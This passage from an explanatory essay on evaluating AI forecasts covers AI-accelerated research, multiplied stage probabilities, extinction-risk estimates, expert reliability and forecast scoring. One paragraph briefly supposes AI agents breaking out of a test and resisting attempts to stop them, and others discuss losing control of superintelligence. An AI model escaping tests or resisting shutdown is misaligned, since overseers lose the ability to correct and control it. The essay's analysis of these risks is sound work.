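| AI research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
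| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to AI coding | Grew 100-fold in six months |

Every result points the same way, so the first premise is already partly true. But none of them measures how much faster AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as much progress. OpenAI's figure counts an input, and a 100-fold increase could mean that a share rose from only 0.1% to 10%. Anthropic's index depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and the company used its own models to do the rating.

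If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. This is only a rough estimate. The speed-up could be greater because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because the work Claude leads still takes time. A modest speed-up fits with Anthropic's report in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. That spring, Benjamin Todd had similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

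### A faster pace in the autumn of 2026

Later reports suggest that the effect has grown. METR studied Anthropic's internal progress using data that the company has not released. In its report, quoted by Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused an acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Leighton Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that by early November, Anthropic had acknowledged that it could be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

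This is evidence against the view that AI has hardly affected AI research. It also weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. But METR calls the 80% a guess, and it used Anthropic's own index of capabilities, which outsiders can't recalculate.

Even a real doubling wouldn't show that progress will run away. Suppose each unit of progress that people make lets AI add half a unit, which lets it add another quarter, and so on. The total is two units, so AI has doubled the pace of progress and is responsible for all of the acceleration. But the feedback is only half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, and progress would slow down if human effort and computing power stopped growing. If each unit led to another 0.9 units instead of half a unit, the total would be ten units, and if it led to a full unit, the total would grow without limit.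 A pace that keeps rising while the number of researchers and chips stays the same would be much better evidence for an explosion than a single doubling.

Woodhouse goes further, writing that if the new pace is real, Anthropic has "largely met its own definition" of recursive self-improvement. But in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added that this had not yet happened and was "not inevitable". A company whose staff and AI systems together work twice as fast hasn't met that definition. METR notes that other people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. This makes it easy to shift between meanings, so Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the term in a technical sense.

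In late September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, an article on the Israeli news site Srugim, they warn that one organisation might gain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and that progress could then move too fast for governments to respond. They want companies to report regularly on how far they have automated their research, independent auditors to work inside the companies, and governments to limit how much advanced systems may improve within a set period.

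The paper's title includes the words "what if", and its recommendations need a weaker premise than Good's argument did. A government has reason to prepare for an explosion it considers unlikely, as it does for a flood, if the damage would be great and there would be little time to act once it began. Someone who thinks β is probably, but not certainly, greater than λ can therefore support the proposals. The signatories' names don't make the third and fourth premises any more certain, and a newspaper that reported the paper as a prediction of an explosion would have left out the condition in its title.

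## How much does a stated probability tell you?

An official deciding how much to prepare for runaway AI progress will want to know how likely it is. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from river records, but forecasters of advanced AI have no such records. Many still publish percentages, some by multiplying smaller estimates that readers can inspect and others by giving only the final number.

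### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the columnist decides that AI will replace accountants only if it masters five kinds of work: bookkeeping, payroll, tax returns, audits and advice. She gives it an 80% chance of mastering each by 2028. Multiplying the five probabilities, as with an argument's uncertain premises, gives 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Multiplying is correct only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. For three steps,

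P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The columnist should have estimated how likely AI is to master audits if it already does bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns, rather than how likely it is as things stand today. An AI that can do those tasks has probably become good at following rules and catching its own mistakes, so audits look easier. If the conditional probabilities are 80%, 90%, 95%, 97% and 98%, multiplying them gives 65%, about twice her figure.

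### Ten stages and 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this method with ten stages. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, their figure for human cost, and that people already use on a large scale.

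| Stage | Estimate, given the stages above |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
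| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest estimate, for running costs, starts from a guess that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think today's computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expect hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. They are very unsure how much computation AGI would need, and give an 80% chance that it is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's.

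They invite readers to substitute their own estimates. The table below shows what happens to the total.

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Nothing can derail progress (last five stages certain) | 1.1% |
| Low enough running costs are certain | 2.5% |
| First five estimates half as high again | 3.0% |
| All ten estimates 80% | 11% |
| All ten estimates 93% | 48% |

Even if the most pessimistic estimate is raised to 100%, the overall probability is only 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this as a sign that their conclusion holds under reasonable disagreement about the individual figures. But every version of the calculation uses the same ten stages, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

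### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake that is easy to make in such calculations. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. But if Trump cleared the first five, Silver's reasons for doubting him would have looked much weaker by the sixth, and 50% would have been too low. Trump's win doesn't itself prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

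A forecaster who doubts that AGI will be cheap has to imagine that people have already invented it and taught it to learn faster than they do. If both successes would have surprised her, she was probably too pessimistic about AI in general and should raise her estimates for the later steps too. This is hard because she has to imagine what caused those successes as well as the successes themselves.

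Yudkowsky also objects that a list of stages can leave out other routes to the outcome, which makes the product too low. For example, a student who needs to average 50 over five exams doesn't need 50 in each. If she has an even chance of scoring 50 or more in any one exam, and her results are independent, she has only a 3% chance of doing so in all five but roughly an even chance of averaging at least 50. Similarly, if AI needs far less computation than a brain, slow progress in hardware may not matter.

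Finally, he complains that people hesitate to write down very high probabilities. Ten stages must average about 99% for their combined probability to reach 90%. A forecaster who never gives a stage more than 90% can't get a combined probability above 35%, however good the evidence. If she split each stage in two and kept the same limit, her maximum would fall to 12%, even though she had learned nothing new.

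Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated most of these objections. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think they have accounted for parallel routes and made their estimates conditional. Their stages don't depend on a particular algorithm, and their estimate for running costs combines the uncertainty about software with the uncertainty about hardware, so good luck with one can make up for bad luck with the other. They also assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours does. But they think such a world would be more likely to have wars and strict regulation, because AGI would alarm governments, so making an estimate conditional can lower it as well as raise it.

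The argument is easier to judge one stage at a time. One stage requires AGI to learn faster than humans, and is given a 40% probability. A critic can object that people learn most physical skills within ten years, so an AI learning at human speed could do the same before 2043, especially if a company trained thousands of copies at once. A defender can answer that if the algorithms for AGI arrive in 2038, only about four years remain. Extra copies also help less when feedback comes slowly from the physical world, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. So 40% is reasonable if the algorithms arrive late, but much too low if they arrive soon.

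Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, though the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can suggest otherwise. A critic still has to say which stage AGI could do without, or which estimate should rise once the earlier stages have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may be right that their strict definition makes AGI by 2043 less likely than the judges thought, but 0.4% is far too precise for an estimate based on ten judgements of this kind. Quoting it as a general prediction about AI also leaves out the conditions about robots and $25 an hour, as well as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' view that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

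People who expect catastrophe can misuse the method too. Suppose one of them argues that humanity will survive only if developers solve 24 separate safety problems at the first attempt, with a 95% chance of solving each. Multiplying these probabilities gives humanity a 29% chance of survival. But developers who had solved 23 problems would probably understand AI well enough to have a better than 95% chance of solving the last, and they may not need to solve all 24.

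Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, multiplied conditional estimates and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. But he warns that averages mislead when the estimates are uncertain by factors of a hundred or more. For example, if one stage has a probability of either 50% or 0.05% and nobody knows which, the average is about 25%, which describes neither case. He prefers to show the whole range of results, and says the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

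### When details make a story convincing

Breaking a prediction into a list of stages tends to make people think it less likely, but telling the same stages as a story can make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates. This can't be right, because any future that includes both events also includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy.

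The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause. *AI 2027* is easier to believe for a similar reason, because each month's events explain the next month's. Yet every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland gave the goals of its fictional AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, so the complete story must be less likely than that.

Showing that one story is unlikely doesn't show that its outcome is unlikely, because other stories could end the same way. If superintelligence could arrive soon in 100 different ways, each with a 0.3% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that it arrives soon is 30%. It helps to estimate the chance of the outcome before reading the story. A reader who gives the outcome 10% beforehand and the full story 20% afterwards has made a mistake, possibly in the original 10%, because a story can't be more likely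 than its outcome.

### "More than 10%"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), agreed with him the next day and did give a number. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes his follow-up, in which he called the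 risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

News outlets soon changed the claim. A summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed the estimate to Anthropic, though the article itself correctly attributed it to Hubinger. A columnist in The Irish Times joked about a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, which moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by 2030, but Hubinger didn't say how he spreads the risk over time. "More than 10%" is also only a minimum, so someone who thought the risk was 90% could have written the same thing.

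Hubinger's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with his employer's assessment, because someone can think that today's models are fairly safe and that a system built in 2032 might not be. In August, Anthropic described the risks it had assessed as low, though with less confidence than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

He gave reasons for concern, but they don't imply a particular percentage. To get one, a reader would also have to estimate how likely superintelligence is within ten years, whether anyone will learn to align it by then, whether governments or companies will stop first, and whether a misaligned system would kill everyone or do less harm. Two people who both say 10% can disagree about all of these. One might give superintelligence a 95% chance of arriving and an 11% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other might reverse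 the two figures. A slowdown in AI progress would reassure the second person much more than the first, and a breakthrough in alignment could reassure either.

According to an article in Prospect, the press showed remarkably little interest in where such claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology knew best. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". He also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to the economist Tim Harford in the Financial Times on 23 September.

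### A reference class, a theory or a judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can yet give a sceptic good reason to accept any particular probability of human extinction by AI. In their view, there are only three ways to justify a probability, and none of them works in this case.

A forecaster can base a probability on a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the one she is predicting. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers they count, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object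 that none of these cases gives any information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that no event has one correct reference class, so the difference between car insurance and AI is a matter of degree.

She can also work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, though none ever has, because they know from thousands of small impacts how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of AI. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a brain, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with wide margins, but even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether anyone would lose control of it.

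What remains is the forecaster's own judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far such judgements agree in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For several months they tried to persuade one another, with money on offer for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

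| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups also disagreed about extinction from all causes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. In *The extinction tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander found it awkward that both groups were so far below his own figure of 33% for AI alone.

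Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, and the institute reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Some of it may also be about timing, since 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what the same people think now.

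The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", as The Irish Times quotes her. The spread shows that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are, and Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give the superforecasters more weight, but they argue that success in predicting elections and wars can't show that someone is good at estimating the chance of an event as rare as an AI catastrophe.

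They don't object to forecasting in general. When they republished the essay in 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that being quantitative is usually good and that they weren't accusing anyone of trying to mislead. They worry that officials will treat a guess as the output of a tested method and use it to restrict what people may do. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

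### Why give a number anyway?

A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. An official who rejects it on those grounds is treating the chance as lower than that. Molly Hickman of Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but one that others will interpret in different ways.

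People can disagree about whether a stated probability is high or low. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times higher than any they would call techno-optimistic. But her number let other people notice the disagreement, which "I'm an optimist" would have hidden.

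Stating numbers also makes contradictions easier to find. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives the attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried", though Hickman meant the example to illustrate something else.

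Rough odds can be enough for a decision. The tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both above the 0.1% needed to justify the £1 billion measure, so the official wouldn't need to know which group was right. But if the measure had only a one in ten chance of working, the disaster would need a probability of at least 1% to justify the cost, and the two medians would lead to opposite decisions. Whether an estimate is too unreliable to use therefore depends on the policy. A very uncertain estimate can justify a cheap precaution but might not justify a ban on AI development.

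Hickman adds that forecasts can be useful for events with no obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters put the probability at 34% in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still saying that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success chosen afterwards is weak evidence, and forecasters have many more past invasions than extinctions to learn from. But the example does show that an estimate can be informative without being calculated from a formula, especially if forecasters keep revising it as events unfold.

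Forecasters can also predict smaller harms, which people can observe. Harford describes a new project involving Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems estimate the chance of disasters caused by AI, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If AI causes more small disasters than forecast, that will be a reason to raise the estimates for larger ones too.

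Extrapolating from small events to large ones works for asteroids because both obey the same physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low risk of extinction, but says the result would describe only today's technology. A run of small accidents with chatbots might be weak evidence about a system able to take over a government. Small harms would be better evidence if they involved the same kind of failure as a takeover, for example if AI agents broke out of a test and resisted attempts to stop them.

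Even a reliable estimate of the total risk wouldn't settle what to do. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. The chance of an asteroid impact is easy to state if we assume nobody intervenes, but advanced AI wouldn't exist without human action. Hubinger's 10% could assume that companies carry on as they are, or it could allow for governments stepping in. Either way, an official can't tell from it whether a proposed law would reduce the risk from 10% to 5% or raise it to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That is itself a forecast about AI and extinction, and if nobody has a sound basis for such forecasts, they need to explain the basis for theirs.

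### Who has to prove what?

Some people reject extreme predictions without discussing probabilities, by saying that the burden of proof is on whoever expects something extraordinary. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, examined this reaction in 2021. He had estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggests that people who say "that's too wild" usually mean that some simple way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely. He considers several of these simple views, each of which provides a starting probability that further evidence can raise or lower.

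| Starting point | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| This is one of 1,000 to 100,000 human centuries | A chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 that it is the most important |
| People have tried to build AGI only since 1956, with fast-growing investment | About a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 |
| The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for 200 years | No sudden jump in growth |
| Growth has mostly sped up over the whole of economic history | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 |

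All of these are simple and use real facts, but they lead to very different expectations. The last two use the same history and differ only in how much of it they cover. To reach even odds, someone who starts from 1 in 1,000 needs evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who starts from 20% needs evidence only four times as likely. When the first person demands extraordinary evidence and the second doesn't, much of their disagreement is about the starting point, which perhaps neither has mentioned.

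Karnofsky concludes that his forecasts face a moderate burden of proof, not an enormous one. His two strongest replies are that a few decades of failure show little when people have been trying for only a few decades, and that a rule against believing wild claims would mislead anyone who did live in the most important century. A sceptic can answer that such a rule would still be right for nearly everyone else, including the many people who have wrongly thought their own cause would decide the future. Karnofsky discloses that three of the four main analyses he relies on came from his own organisation.

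Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants a government to restrict AI, because they believe a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Others would place it on AI companies, just as drug makers must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. These are rules about who should bear the consequences of being wrong. Both need a moral or political defence, and neither makes extinction more or less likely.

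Accountants have kept their jobs through calculators, spreadsheets and tax software, so someone arguing with the columnist may say that they will keep them by default. The columnist may reply that AI has repeatedly done things people said it couldn't, so by default it will learn accounting too. Each has chosen a reference class and should give a reason to think that accountants in 2028 belong in it.

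## How much do expertise and past accuracy count?

The columnist could also defend her prediction by appealing to authority. The people who build AI say that it will do accountants' work by 2028, she might write, and they should know. Written out, this argument needs three premises that she hasn't stated:

1. People who build AI systems say that AI will do accountants' work by 2028.
2. (Unstated) Building AI systems makes people good at predicting when AI will take over a particular job.
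3. (Unstated) These people are saying what they believe, and their interests haven't distorted their judgement.
4. (Unstated) Most other people who know as much agree with them.
5. So AI will probably do accountants' work by 2028.

Relying on experts is often reasonable, because nobody can check everything themselves. Armstrong and colleagues say that in a field as difficult as AI, judgement formed over years of related work may be the best tool available, and that outsiders shouldn't confidently dismiss it. But experts can be wrong. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) evaluates arguments from expert opinion with critical questions (the usual list has six), like those he attached to arguments from analogy.

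| Question | Applied to the columnist's experts |
|---|---|
| How credible is this person as an expert? | Some do AI research, while others run companies that employ researchers |
| Is the claim in the person's own field? | It is about accounting firms and the law as well as software |
| What did the person say that implies the claim? | "AI could do most bookkeeping" doesn't imply that accountants will lose their jobs |
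| Is the person trustworthy? | Some of them sell the software |
| Do other experts agree? | Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates for AGI than some company heads do |
| What evidence does the person have? | A published test on real accounts would be better than a feeling |

When an expert is famous, readers can easily overlook whether a prediction falls within the expert's field. Geoffrey Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone when he made his prediction about radiologists, but the prediction also depended on what radiologists do all day. Armstrong and colleagues recommend imagining that a prediction from outside someone's field came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the change of author makes the prediction more or less convincing, the reader has been judging the author instead of the argument.

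Agreement among experts adds less support when they share the same biases. Marin's *The Appeal to Expert Opinion in Contexts of Political Deliberation* treats Walton's approach as a practical way for non-specialists to assess an expert's bias, and also considers the bias of whole groups. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. If ten engineers at one company have seen the same internal results and own the same shares, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views separately.

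### "They would say that"

The head of an AI company has a reason to say its software will soon replace accountants, since investors and customers may pay more if they believe it. That incentive is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that it's false.

Checking sometimes finds a real problem. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it in a public chatbot ranking, though it differed substantially from the model Meta released. They also report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. That access is a reason to want a score on problems OpenAI has never seen, though it doesn't prove that the company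 used the answers.

People who doubt AI have interests too. An accountants' association would like its members to seem irreplaceable, and a commentator who has spent years calling AI overrated would find it embarrassing to change his mind. It can also be hard to tell whose interests a claim serves. Some people dismissed the warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 as advertising for a powerful product, while others thought the researchers were speaking against their employers' interests. People who speak against their own interests are more likely to be sincere, but they may still be wrong.

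### Where experts do well

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose experts perform well with those whose experts perform badly. He concluded that the nature of the task mattered most. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they soon find out whether they were right, and when they can break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively. Weather forecasters meet these conditions because they predict the weather every day and see the result the next. Shanteau also listed accountants among the experts who perform well and stockbrokers among those who perform badly.

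| Condition | An AI system's test score next year | The date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Within a year | None until it arrives |
| Repetition | Many tests and many models | One event |
| Parts that can be analysed separately | Past scores, spending, the test's maximum | Possible, but many of the parts are unknown too |
| Objective analysis | Published results | People disagree about the definition |

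An AI researcher's experience should help her more in predicting how models will score on tests next year than in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. She may also have seen models that her company hasn't released, which would give her an advantage over outsiders in predicting perhaps the next few months.

Armstrong and colleagues think forecasters can improve their chances by making their task more like the ones experts do well. They can divide the problem up, test themselves on near-term predictions, or write their reasoning down as a simple model and use the model's answer. Studies of expert judgement have found that experts are often better at designing a model than at predicting directly.

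### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. Over about twenty years, he collected more than 80,000 estimates from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did hardly any better than well-informed people from other fields. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure to happen did not.

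How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications. Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and readily corrected themselves "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range predictions within their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away evidence against their theory. Experts who often appeared in the media also tended to be less accurate.

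Tetlock studied politics and economics, so his results may not apply directly to engineers making predictions about their own products. In later tournaments he found that some volunteers, the superforecasters, were consistently accurate. They answered precise questions, most of which resolved within about a year, and regularly received scores. Shanteau would have expected people to do well under these conditions.

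Confident experts who are often wrong often keep their audiences. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone, volunteers compared the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers. They tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities, although he was overconfident, apparently because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people acting as jurors also believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one at first. But when both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, the jurors put more trust in the one who had been less sure of it.

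So confidence can backfire once people notice a mistake. A columnist who confidently predicts next month's interest rate takes that risk, but if she predicts human-level AI in twenty years, she can benefit from sounding confident for most of her career before anyone can find out whether she was right.

### The experts of 1955 and the outsider of 1965

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop would have done well on Walton's question about expertise. Besides Claude Shannon, they were John McCarthy, a mathematician; Marvin Minsky, who had worked extensively with neural networks; and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the IBM 701. Some of them had built working computers, so they had plenty of feedback about what computers could do, but it came mainly from tasks such as calculation and almost none of it concerned language or forming concepts. The IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory. As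 Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent had to assume that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

Sarma and colleagues note that people often exaggerate the early hype about AI, which came from a few prominent researchers, and that Shannon, one of the organisers, was considerably more cautious.

Ten years later, Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. As a philosopher, he would have failed Walton's question about fields. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. He had noticed that early successes tended to lead to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He also explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. Armstrong and colleagues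 credit him with often being right for the right reasons.

Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as a limit. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that people could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. Digital computers later became better at chess than any human and learned to translate most texts at least intelligibly. He hadn't allowed for researchers finding new methods.

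In 1965 a sensible reader would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus and been wrong, but that doesn't mean readers should generally prefer outsiders. People remember Dreyfus because so much of his criticism proved correct, and have forgotten most of the outsiders who were mistaken. Still, readers had some reason to pay attention to his paper, because he knew the research well and made claims that events could refute. Armstrong and colleagues think the experts should at least have accepted that he might be right and watched to see whether the pattern he described continued.

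### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to find out whether experts generally predict AI better than other people, which two famous cases can't show. Their database contained 257 predictions made since 1950. They used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. They counted 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

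Expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Among the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

Four years later, Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Several columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, and one of these was called "expert authority". It appears to have marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, including those by non-experts who relied on what experts thought. In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, exactly the sizes of the two groups. Armstrong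 and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Because of the mistake, an AI researcher who gave reasons for her date could count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups. The comparison therefore showed nothing about whether experts and non-experts give different dates. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

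| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it, so the AGI researchers' early dates could reflect who enters the field rather than what researchers learn there.

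The correction removed a reason to think that expertise doesn't help, but it gave no reason to think it does. It also didn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reasons for doubting experts' dates: the predictions they had labelled as expert were often fifty years apart, and people who predict AGI still get no feedback.

The original finding is still cited without the correction. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, before anyone noticed the error. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that an analysis of 95 predictions had found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". That passage doesn't mention Grace's correction, published ten years earlier. The RAND team say they checked every reference, but such a check could easily miss the error because the 2012 paper does make the claim. Finding the error required looking at the data, as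 Grace did, or searching for later criticism of the paper.

### Scoring a forecaster

A person's past predictions may be a better guide than her job title. If she gave probabilities, readers can check her calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happened. For example, about nine in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely happen.

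The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy with a single number. For each prediction, take the stated probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for N predictions is the average squared gap:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the columnist makes ten predictions, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. Each correct prediction adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. Her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10, or 0.33, so she would have done better by saying 50% every time.

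| Probabilities for the same ten events | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | No | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | No | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | Yes | 0.24 |
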